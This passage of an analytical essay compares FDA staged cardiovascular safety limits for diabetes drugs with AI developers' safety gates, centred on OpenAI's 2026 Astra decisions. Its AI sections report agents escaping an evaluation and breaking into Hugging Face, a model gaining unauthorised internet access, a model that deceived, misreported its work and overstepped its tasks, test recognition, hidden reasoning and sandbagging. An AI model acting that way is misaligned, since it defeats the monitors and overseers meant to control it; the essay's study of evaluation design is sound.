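| 1.3 | 44% | 2.5% |
| 1.5 | 17% | 0.01% |
| 1.8 | 2.5% | Practically never |

A drug that raises heart risk by half would have about a one-in-six chance of going on sale, and the second trial would almost certainly detect the increase. The first limit is therefore defensible only if the second trial takes place.

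FDA also warned that an estimated ratio of 1.5 would not be reassuring, even if the upper end of the interval was below 1.8. A company would need more than 460 events to get such a result, and the lower end of the interval would then be above 1.25. The drug would meet the limit even though the data had established an increase in risk of at least 25%. Any gate with a generous margin has the same problem, which can be solved by adding a second condition, for example that the data must not establish any increase in risk.

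Companies had to arrange in advance for an independent committee to judge every suspected event without knowing who had received the drug. The events had to include cardiovascular death, heart attack and stroke, and could include others, such as urgent operations to reopen an artery. Each company also had to write a protocol beforehand that specified the outcomes and statistical methods for combining its trials. FDA wanted older and sicker patients in these trials, partly because they have more events and partly because they would be taking the drug once it was approved.

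A company could meet the second limit either with a single trial or by combining a safety trial from before approval with a similar one from after it. The guidance sets no deadline for choosing, so a company could in principle wait to see which option gave the more favourable result.

Companies met the first limit in different ways, as examples from Chong's slides show.

| Drug | Data for the first limit | Events | Ratio and 95% interval |
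|---|---|---|---|
| Dapagliflozin | Earlier trials, combined | 178 | 0.81 (0.59 to 1.09) |
| Canagliflozin | Earlier trials plus an early look at a large heart trial | 201 | 0.91 (0.68 to 1.22) |
| Alogliptin | An early look at a large heart trial | 83 | 0.81 (0.44 to 1.5, at 99.5%) |
| Semaglutide | A smaller heart trial of its own | 254 | 0.74 (0.58 to 0.95) |

### EXAMINE and its two limits

The alogliptin trial, EXAMINE, tested both limits. In it, 5,380 patients received either alogliptin or a placebo on top of their usual treatment (White, Cannon and colleagues, 2013, *Alogliptin after Acute Coronary Syndrome in Patients with Type 2 Diabetes*). All had recently been in hospital with a heart attack or unstable angina, so cardiovascular events came quickly.

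The investigators planned up to four analyses against the 1.8 limit, after 80, 100, 125 and 150 events. If all four failed, the trial would stop. If one succeeded, the trial would continue, and the investigators would test the 1.3 limit after 550 events and, if necessary, again after 650. They allowed a 2.5% chance of a false pass for each limit and divided it among the analyses of that limit. They did not have to divide a single 2.5% between the two limits, because a drug had to meet both.

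The first analysis, after 83 events, gave an upper bound of 1.51. After 550 events, the hazard ratio, a risk ratio that accounts for when events happen, was 0.96, with an upper bound of 1.17. Alogliptin had therefore met both limits. The trial then stopped because it had less than a 20% chance of showing a benefit by 650 events. In the final count, 305 patients on alogliptin and 316 on placebo had an event, and the upper bound was 1.16.

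The first 83 events counted towards both verdicts. Reusing them was sound because the investigators had planned it and kept the drug and the outcome the same. They also had to stop the early result from influencing the rest of the trial. An independent statistician did the first analysis and gave it to the monitoring committee, and regulators then reviewed it. Nobody involved in that analysis could afterwards help run the trial, prepare its data or communicate with the people doing that work.

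### SAVOR-TIMI 53 and heart failure

Scirica, Bhatt and colleagues (2013), in *Saxagliptin and Cardiovascular Outcomes in Patients with Type 2 Diabetes Mellitus*, report a larger trial that followed 16,492 patients for a median of 2.1 years. The main outcome, cardiovascular death, heart attack or stroke, occurred in 613 patients on saxagliptin and 609 on placebo. The hazard ratio was 1.00, with a confidence interval from 0.89 to 1.12, so the drug easily met the 1.3 limit.

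But 289 patients on saxagliptin were admitted to hospital with heart failure, compared with 228 on placebo. The ratio was 1.27, with an interval from 1.07 to 1.51, and there was about one extra admission for every 140 patients. If FDA had applied its 1.3 limit to heart failure, saxagliptin would not have passed. The gate's outcome did not include heart failure. A broader secondary outcome did, along with heart attacks, strokes and several other events, but its ratio was only 1.02. The 61 extra admissions had little effect on that ratio because each group had more than a thousand events.

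Scirica and colleagues had not expected this result and cautioned that it could be a false positive because they had examined many outcomes. Their main table lists 11, and the *p*-value for heart failure was 0.007. If the drug had no effect and the outcomes were independent, at least one of the 11 would reach that level about 7% of the time, so both caution and concern were reasonable.

EXAMINE was a separate trial of a related drug, alogliptin. Heart failure led to hospital admission for 106 patients on alogliptin and 89 on placebo, a ratio of 1.19 with an interval from 0.90 to 1.58. This neither confirms the harm nor rules it out, and FDA said it did not know whether a longer trial would have found the same increase. A follow-up analysis of the saxagliptin data, *Heart failure, saxagliptin, and diabetes mellitus* (2014), found the largest increase in patients who already had heart failure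 or kidney disease, or whose blood tests showed signs of heart strain. That pattern is biologically plausible, but it cannot confirm the problem because it comes from the same data that first suggested it.

SAVOR-TIMI 53 also found that saxagliptin did not reduce the risk of major cardiovascular events, correcting an earlier impression that the drug roughly halved it. That impression came from the trials before approval, in which 0.7% of patients on saxagliptin had an event, compared with 1.3% of the others. Those trials recorded only 40 events, while SAVOR-TIMI 53 recorded 1,222.

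### How LIGHT lost its second stage

The FDA applied a similar staged rule to Contrave, an obesity drug that combines naltrexone and bupropion. Nissen, Wolski and colleagues (2016) recall in *Effect of Naltrexone-Bupropion on Major Adverse Cardiovascular Events* that the withdrawal of two other obesity drugs had caused controversy about the heart safety of such treatments. In their trial, LIGHT, nearly 9,000 overweight or obese patients took the drug or a placebo.

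The first analysis came after a quarter of the planned events. TCTMD's *Controversial LIGHT Trial Now Published but Fails to Illuminate CV Risks* reports that this analysis ruled out a doubling of risk and that FDA approved the drug in 2014. The analysis estimated 41% fewer events on the drug (a hazard ratio of 0.59). Orexigen, the drug's developer, then claimed a heart benefit in a public patent application and a public securities filing while the trial was still running.

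By the time half the planned events had occurred, most of the benefit had disappeared. Cleveland Clinic (2016), whose researchers led the trial, reports 90 patients with an event on the drug and 102 on placebo, a ratio of about 0.88. If the first quarter contained about 95 events in the ratio 0.59, they were split roughly 35 to 60. The second quarter then had about 55 events on the drug and 42 on placebo, a ratio of about 1.3, favoring placebo. The early benefit had always been suspicious because, according to the medical news site MDedge, it came almost entirely from a 12-to-1 difference in deaths among patients who had stopped taking the drug.

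The companies halted the trial in May 2015 at the steering committee's request. Steven Nissen, who led the study, told TCTMD that the committee had not wanted to stop but had to because the early data had been released. Patients who believe that a drug protects the heart have good reason to leave a placebo group, as do their doctors to advise it. With too few events, the investigators could confirm only that the drug does not double the risk, which they had already shown before approval. A final analysis of 64% of the planned events also found no significant difference. Many patients in both groups had stopped their treatment by then, which would make a harmful drug look more like a placebo.

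Approval necessarily reveals that a drug met the first limit, but this gives away fairly little. By Chong's figures, a drug can meet a limit of 2.0 with 88 events and an estimated ratio as high as 1.32, so outsiders who know only that it passed can't tell whether the estimate pointed to benefit or harm. Orexigen released its estimate, the kind of early result that EXAMINE's rules were meant to keep confidential. A team that reports a provisional pass should likewise publish the verdict but keep the count confidential until the second stage ends.

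Nobody has yet replaced the lost evidence. Orexigen began another heart trial, but MedPath's *Naltrexone/Bupropion Cardiovascular Outcomes Study* lists it as terminated. DecenTrialz's *Effect of Naltrexone Hydrochloride ER and Bupropion Hydrochloride ER Combination* shows that a third trial, from Currax Pharmaceuticals, was still recruiting patients in March 2026, more than a decade after the drug's approval.

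### Was the rule worth its cost?

The trials were very large. SAVOR-TIMI 53 alone took more than 33,000 patient-years. By 2018, companies had completed such trials for eight diabetes drugs, and none of the drugs increased the risk of the main outcome. These results can make the rule seem unnecessary.

Eight passes are weaker evidence than they seem. Even if the eight drugs were independent draws from all new diabetes drugs, the upper confidence bound on the share of harmful ones would be 31%. But they belong to only three classes, so they provide less information than eight unrelated drugs would. A company that expected its drug to fail may also have abandoned it before a large trial, in which case the rule worked but the trial results don't show it.

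The complaint that the limits were arbitrary is harder to answer. *Clinical Development Approaches and Statistical Methodologies to Prospectively Assess the Cardiovascular Risk* (2015) points out that European regulators asked for similar evidence but set no fixed limits. FDA's guidance did set limits, but it did not derive them from an acceptable amount of harm. Suppose a million patients take a drug and 3% of them would have an event each year without it. A true ratio of 1.3 then means 9,000 extra events a year, and a ratio of 1.8 means 24,000. FDA may have had good reasons to tolerate that uncertainty for a time.

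The best defence of the rule is that the trials found, by accident, that some diabetes drugs reduce heart risk. Among patients with high heart risk in the empagliflozin trial, 3.7% of those on the drug died of cardiovascular disease, compared with 5.9% of those on placebo. In December 2016 FDA approved empagliflozin for preventing such deaths, the first approval of its kind for a diabetes drug. Trials of liraglutide, semaglutide and canagliflozin also found fewer major cardiovascular events among patients on the drugs.

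The trials also revealed harms. In the semaglutide trial, 50 patients on the drug developed complications of diabetic eye disease, against 29 on placebo, a ratio of 1.76. Canagliflozin's trials showed an increase in amputations. Chong's slides list both, along with heart failure, as dangers that the earlier trials had missed.

These discoveries are a good reason to run large, long trials in patients who are likely to have events, but not to set the limits at 1.8 or 1.3, since neither number was used in making them. Still, companies would probably not have paid for trials of this size if they had not been required to meet a limit.

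### The 2018 committee and the 2020 draft

In October 2018 FDA asked its advisers whether every new diabetes drug should still have to rule out an unacceptable heart risk, even when nothing in its development suggested such a risk. Citeline's *Diabetes Drugs* reports that members urged FDA to move away from the two-step approach, which would mean longer and broader trials before approval. They also wanted FDA to look beyond heart attacks and strokes, and to require later trials only when there were signs of risk.

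FDA withdrew the 2008 guidance in March 2020 and published a draft to replace it. Mezher (2020), in *FDA Revamps Safety Testing for new Type 2 Diabetes Drugs*, notes that the draft no longer expects every company to rule out a specific degree of heart risk. FDA's *Type 2 Diabetes Mellitus* (2020) sets minimum amounts of data instead:

- at least 4,000 patient-years on the new drug in the main trials before approval;
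- at least 1,500 patients on it for a year or more, and 500 for two years or more;
- at least 500 patients with moderate or severe kidney disease, 600 with cardiovascular disease and 600 over the age of 65, with some overlap allowed.

Companies should still collect reports of cardiovascular events rigorously and adjudicate them, though the draft does not specify who should adjudicate. If a particular concern arises, FDA may also ask for data on enough events to rule out a meaningful risk.

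If the comparison group is as large as the group on the drug and 1% of patients have a major event each year, trials that meet these minimums would produce about 80 events. A harmless drug would then typically have an upper bound of about 1.55, which is low enough for the old first limit but not for the second. The new approach is better suited to finding kidney problems or heart failure, because it guarantees that vulnerable patients take part. But FDA has in effect improved the first stage and replaced the gate with its own judgement. A company can supply all the required data without ruling out a large heart risk, and no written rule then decides the result.

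That may be sensible for a regulator with experienced staff and the power to demand another trial. It is riskier for an organisation that judges its own product, because requiring a minimum amount of data does not commit it to withholding anything.

The change is also unfinished. In its 2020 Federal Register notice, FDA asked the public how many patients would be enough and whether independent experts need to judge the events. It received four comments. In May 2026, FDA still described the document on its website as a draft and "not for implementation".

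## Staged gates at AI developers

AI developers also judge their own products, using gates that combine written thresholds with considerable discretion. OpenAI's gate is a useful case because the company applied it in the summer of 2026 to a model that could break into well-defended computer systems.

### Two tiers of tests at OpenAI

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers three capabilities that could lead to mass casualties or economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars: helping to make biological or chemical weapons, carrying out cyberattacks, and speeding up AI research. Each capability has two levels, High and Critical. A model at the High level makes existing dangers much worse, and OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before releasing it. A model at the Critical level could create a new kind of danger, and OpenAI must have safeguards even while developing it.

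The first tier consists of *scalable evaluations*, automated tests that stand in for the dangerous capability. Each has an *indicative threshold*, a score that OpenAI chooses in advance as a sign that a model may have reached one of the levels. OpenAI runs these tests on every covered model before deployment. An internal committee, the Safety Advisory Group, reviews the results and can conclude that the model has or hasn't reached the level, or ask for the second tier. That tier consists of *deep dives*, such as attacks by human experts, assessments by outsiders and laboratory studies like the Active Site trial. The group bases its conclusion on "holistic judgment" of all the evidence. OpenAI's leadership then approves or rejects the group's recommendations.

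In this procedure, the first-stage results mainly serve as permission to skip the deep dive, which a model can do if it scores low on the automated tests. In the earlier example, a good first stage gave the team permission to hold the gate. The group also uses the first-stage results as evidence, weighing them together with any deep-dive findings. OpenAI has not fixed in advance how much each result counts, so the group can decide which to trust after seeing both.

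AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* calls the document better than its predecessor but underspecified. One complaint is that the sections on safeguards mostly don't say how sure OpenAI must be that the safeguards work. That seems right, since OpenAI promises safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk, which leaves both the margin and the confidence level open.

OpenAI has apparently not replaced this version. In a separate May 2026 document about its legal duties in California and the European Union, OpenAI described the framework as the foundation of its approach (OpenAI, 2026). In August it promised to revise the framework, but in September it still used the 2025 definition of Critical almost word for word.

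### When the cheap tests miss a danger

If a model stays below every indicative threshold, the Safety Advisory Group may recommend no further action. As with the log scanner, a dangerous model that the automated tests miss may then never get a closer look.

OpenAI tries to make such misses rare. It tests a version of the model that almost never refuses, gives it the best available tools, and treats the result as a lower bound on what the model can do. It also plans periodic deep dives to check the automated tests, but the framework does not require one for any particular model with low scores. OpenAI could run deep dives on a random sample of those models. It could also run the automated tests on models it has already placed at the High level, as a positive control.

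A related miss occurred in 2026. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that staff trying out a model trained for long tasks saw failures that the company's pre-deployment tests had missed. OpenAI paused access, built new tests from those failures, added monitoring and restored limited access. The failures concerned the model's behavior rather than its capabilities, but they reached the second stage in the same way. The new tests can show that the model no longer makes those mistakes, but they are much weaker evidence about other kinds of mistake. To test for those, OpenAI would need tasks that it had not derived from the known failures.

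### What triggers fuller testing at other developers

OpenAI sets a score in advance, while Anthropic and Google DeepMind at first set a schedule for testing. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of October 2024 called for a comprehensive assessment when a model had at least four times the effective compute of the last model assessed, or after six months of further fine-tuning and similar improvements. Effective compute is the computing power used in training, adjusted for better algorithms. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of May 2024 aimed to test models at every sixfold increase in effective compute and after every three months of fine-tuning progress. OpenAI's first framework, from 2023, called for tests at every doubling.

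With a schedule, a model can't avoid the fuller assessment by scoring low on a preliminary test. But a dangerous ability may appear between two scheduled assessments, and a sixfold interval makes this more likely than a doubling does. A schedule also determines only when to test, so the developer still needs a criterion for judging the result. METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI*, a template for developers that are not yet at the frontier, takes a third approach, starting with preliminary, low-cost evaluations.

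Developers also differ in what they promise to do after a bad result. An early edition of METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* found that every policy it examined set conditions for halting development if safeguards were too weak. But in February 2026, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development whenever it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported at the time that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

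The argument for this change is that a developer that stops alone may lose ground to less careful rivals without making anyone safer. One objection is that at most one developer can have a significant lead at any moment, so if every developer adopted the same rule, all the others would be exempt. The change also makes the consequence of a fail depend on something other than the model's safety. OpenAI's framework has a narrower exception. If a rival releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its requirements, but only if this does not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the reduction and stay more protective than the rival.

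### The hold and restart of August 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped from a cybersecurity evaluation and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Soon after, OpenAI found that Astra, an unreleased model that had played no part in the break-in, was unusually good at hacking.

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it "cannot rule out" that Astra had reached the Critical level. It immediately paused any work on Astra that did not meet stricter security controls. This puts the burden of proof in the right place, because OpenAI treated the danger as real when the result was inconclusive.

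The final finding came on 1 September, in OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026). Astra had scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of whether models can turn known security flaws into working attacks, so the benchmark could not measure any further ability. OpenAI also worried that the model had seen some of the material in training. It therefore built a new test from 20 serious flaws disclosed more recently, and had experts direct Astra at a hardened browser and operating system. Astra found previously unknown flaws in both and turned them into working attacks.

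OpenAI was less prepared for what a Critical rating would require. Under the framework, it must halt development of a Critical model until it has specified what safeguards would meet a Critical standard. It had expected to update the framework before any of its models reached that level, but Astra reached it sooner. OpenAI therefore defined the stricter controls while it was already testing the model, and then judged that Astra's safeguards were good enough for release. The controls may well be demanding, since they delayed OpenAI's research at considerable cost, but outsiders have no standard written beforehand to compare them with.

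OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026) describes the clearest example of a two-stage design. For two weeks, OpenAI had paused reinforcement learning (training that rewards a model for succeeding at tasks) on its latest models intended for release. It then kept its largest planned training run on hold while it did smaller runs and evaluations to assess how the models behaved, check the safeguards and gather more evidence of alignment, meaning that a model acts as its developers intend.

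The large run restarted on 28 August because, according to *Path to Astra*, new safety and security requirements were in place. The paper does not report how many smaller runs OpenAI did, what the results were or which result would have prolonged the hold. The restart may have depended on those results, or only on finishing the engineering work. Neither the August announcement nor *Path to Astra* gives a numerical criterion for restarting.

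OpenAI's later document, *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, comes closer to a staged gate. It proposes requiring structured safety documentation before developers continue any frontier reinforcement-learning run. Ideally, this would be a *safety case*, which *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. OpenAI describes safety cases as an aspiration for now. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that the guidelines include "blocking thresholds" for how often models recognise that they are being tested, but gives no figures.

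OpenAI's most precise published rule from August applies when its monitors detect a likely violation of a critical security boundary. Staff then have 30 minutes to establish conclusively that the alarm is false. If they can't, they should pause the activity. The rule has most of what a criterion needs, including a deadline, a consequence and a default that favours safety.

The new requirements soon failed. On 20 September, a model in training used a flaw in the network's configuration to gain limited access to the internet, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese news report. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days. Because requirements can be in place without working, a restart criterion should state how many breakout attempts the controls must withstand.

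### Astra's internal gate and the shelved GPT-6.1

Before OpenAI's staff could use Astra more widely, the model had to go through what OpenAI calls a mandatory alignment-evaluation gate. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes the gate as "blocking", so a bad result should have stopped internal use, but it does not state what result would count as bad. Most of the alignment results OpenAI published at launch compare Astra with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and Astra usually does better.

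One comparison used the hardest tasks from the evaluation in which the July agents had broken out. OpenAI added tempting targets that a model could attack instead of solving its task. Sol tried to reach them in 56% of tests, and Astra in none. Sol works as a positive control because its result shows that the tasks can provoke the harmful behaviour. But *Path to Astra* does not give the number of tests, so readers can't calculate an upper confidence bound on Astra's rate.

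A government test gave the opposite ranking. Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns* describes simulations by the UK's AI Security Institute in which models could carry out supply-chain attacks, slipping malicious code into software that other people use. Astra completed an unauthorised attack in 29.2% of runs, and Sol did so in 6.3%. In some runs Astra continued even after explicit instructions that anything not listed was out of bounds. The institute tested the models without OpenAI's standard safeguards.

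Both results could be correct. A more capable model may complete more attacks even if it attempts no more of them, because completing an attack also takes skill. The two tests also present different temptations. The disagreement is still a serious problem for a gate. Astra would look excellent on one test and alarming on the other, so a developer that has not named its test in advance can choose between them afterwards.

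In late September, OpenAI shelved its next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that the model was more deceptive in tests than its predecessor, sometimes misreported what it had done and tended to go beyond its authorised tasks. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that it "didn't quite meet the bar". Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* adds that the model had become better at finishing complex tasks, and that Jain finds it hard to keep an agent within its limits while letting it work through obstacles.

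This is good evidence that OpenAI's gate can stop a release, even one with a planned date and commercial value. But OpenAI has not said what the bar was or how far the model fell short, and outsiders cannot tell whether the original Astra would have met the same bar. If GPT-6.1 was clearly worse than its predecessor, a simple non-inferiority rule would also have stopped it, and OpenAI could have published that rule beforehand.

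### Can small training runs speak for a large one?

OpenAI's plan in August depended on using smaller training runs to learn about a large one. Small runs are most useful for testing equipment such as monitors and sandboxes. If monitors miss planted escape attempts during a small run, OpenAI has no reason to trust them during a large one. Success in a small run is weaker evidence, because a stronger model may escape from a sandbox that held a weaker one.

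Behaviour is harder still to predict. Suppose a developer does two small training runs, the second with four times the compute of the first. It tests each model on 1,000 tasks, and the first oversteps in 4 of them and the second in 8. If the rate keeps rising in the same way, a run with ten times the compute of the second would produce a model that oversteps in about 2.5% of tasks, but the 95% interval around that prediction runs from roughly 0.2% to 30%. This range also assumes that the trend continues, and the main worry is that something new will appear at the larger scale.

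More test tasks would narrow the interval but would not add training runs. If five small training runs all produce well-behaved models, the upper confidence bound on the share of such runs that produce badly behaved models is 45%, no matter how many tasks each model completed. That bound applies only to runs of the same size and kind.

OpenAI called the first Astra model its most aligned model to date, yet the next version was less reliable at staying within its limits. If evidence about one model does not apply to the next version, evidence from a small run may not apply to one many times larger.

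The large run itself is a better source of evidence. A developer can save a copy of the model at regular points, test each copy and continue only if it meets a written limit. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (December 2026) describes tracking signs of misalignment throughout training and using them to decide whether to continue, change or pause a run. Frequent checks also cause false alarms. If each of 20 independent checks has a 5% chance of stopping a sound run, there is a 64% chance that at least one will stop it. The developer can make each limit less sensitive or accept some unnecessary pauses, which usually do much less harm than missing a real problem.

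Small runs are a sound basis for deciding whether to begin a large run and how to monitor it, but they can't replace tests of the large model.

### Models that recognise tests

A gate is informative only if the model behaves in the test as it would in use. Suppose a model oversteps in 5% of real tasks but never when it recognises a test, and it recognises 80% of tests. It will then overstep in only 1% of test runs. If 299 test runs are all clean, only the 60 or so that the model didn't recognise as tests provide information about real use, so the upper confidence bound for real use is 4.9% instead of 1%. A second stage doesn't help if the model recognises both stages as tests.

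A gate can produce false fails as well as false passes when models recognise it. In a study that OpenAI describes in *How we measure alignment*, models that often reasoned about the test itself respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. OpenAI found this somewhat surprising. A possible reason is that a model may ignore a warning it would otherwise obey if it believes the test is meant to measure its hacking skill. The UK institute also cautions that Astra may have acted differently because it knew it was in a simulation, so the figure of 29.2% could be too high or too low.

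OpenAI's study also found that models with better test scores tended to behave better in real use. This supports using tests to compare models more than using them to establish an absolute rate. A non-inferiority test against an older model may still work when a fixed limit of 1% does not. But the comparison fails if the new model recognises more tests as tests than the old one did. OpenAI warns that an environment that seemed realistic to one generation of models may look artificial to the next. The developer should therefore measure recognition again at the gate rather than rely on the first-stage figure.

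Blocking thresholds for test recognition are a sensible idea, but they depend on detecting when a model recognizes a test. One source of evidence is the model's *chain of thought*, the written reasoning it produces before it acts. OpenAI reports that Astra controls this text better than Sol does and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. If the measured rate of recognition falls, the tests may have become more realistic, or the model may have stopped mentioning its suspicions. The developer could include some obviously artificial tasks as a positive control. If the monitors find no recognition even in those tasks, a low rate elsewhere is only weak evidence that the model didn't recognize the tests.

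The capability tests have a related weakness. When OpenAI instructed Astra to underperform on purpose, which researchers call *sandbagging*, the model could do so without detection. Because Astra was following instructions, this result doesn't show that it tends to sandbag. Undetected sandbagging matters most in the first tier, where a low score can end the investigation. OpenAI's framework suggests using a conservative upper estimate of what the model could have scored, but a developer can do that only if it suspects sandbagging.

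More realistic tests help with both problems. OpenAI replayed more than 54,000 of its own coding tasks in simulation and found about half as many serious flags for Astra as for Sol. With so many tasks, the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. It is still unclear whether the model detected that the tools' responses were simulated, and whether the monitors caught everything the model did.

### Judgement and fixed criteria

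OpenAI's experience in 2026 gives some good reasons to use judgement, because people noticed things that a rule written months earlier would probably have missed. The company tightened controls on Astra before it had a final result. A fixed limit on ExploitBench would have helped little once the model reached 100%, and a list of known failures could not have included the ones staff discovered through internal use.

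All of these decisions made OpenAI more cautious. The decisions to restart and to release are different, because the company had commercial reasons to make them and outsiders know only that it was satisfied. This suggests that, as in the gate document for the agent, a developer can use judgement to stop but should need a written criterion to go ahead. For the August hold, that criterion could have covered each of the three stated aims.

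| Aim of the smaller runs | A limit that OpenAI could have published on 18 August |
|---|---|
| Assess behaviour | The models make no attempt to leave the sandbox in 299 new, independent tasks |
| Check the safeguards | The monitors catch all of 59 planted escape attempts within 30 minutes |
| Show alignment | The upper confidence bound on the increase in serious flags, compared with the last released model, is below a stated margin |

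Meeting the first limit would support a claim that the rate is below 1% for the small models. Meeting the second would show, with 95% confidence, that the monitors catch more than 95% of attempts like the planted ones. Meeting both would not prove the large run safe, but an outsider could check whether OpenAI had done so.

OpenAI has since added more people to the decision. According to IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, the September guidelines would let each of several senior managers veto a training run. The managers would all read the same safety case, so they would often miss the same flaw. If three managers each spotted a flaw half the time, a flawed run would get past all of them more often than the one time in eight expected if they judged independently. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), from November, divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external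 deployment, and requires a safety review before each move to the next stage.

Outside evaluators also have a larger role. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI will give four organisations access to its internal models and systems. METR will assess alignment and monitoring, focusing on OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run so that it does not have to infer from smaller runs. Apollo Research will examine whether OpenAI's models could secretly work against their developers. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of organisations but argues that the arrangement falls short of OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman's pledge to give evaluators the same access as employees. Under Apollo's terms, OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information from its reports, but may not request removals merely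 because a finding is unfavourable.

In late 2026 OpenAI also proposed that developers agree on shared limits and show that their safeguards are adequate before passing each one. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), an AI-assisted news digest, reports that the first check would concern how well people can monitor a model. OpenAI argues that shared rules would make it easier for a developer to hold back without falling behind rivals, which would address the argument that competition justifies dropping a pledge to pause. The proposal does not yet specify the threshold or what a developer would have to show to pass.
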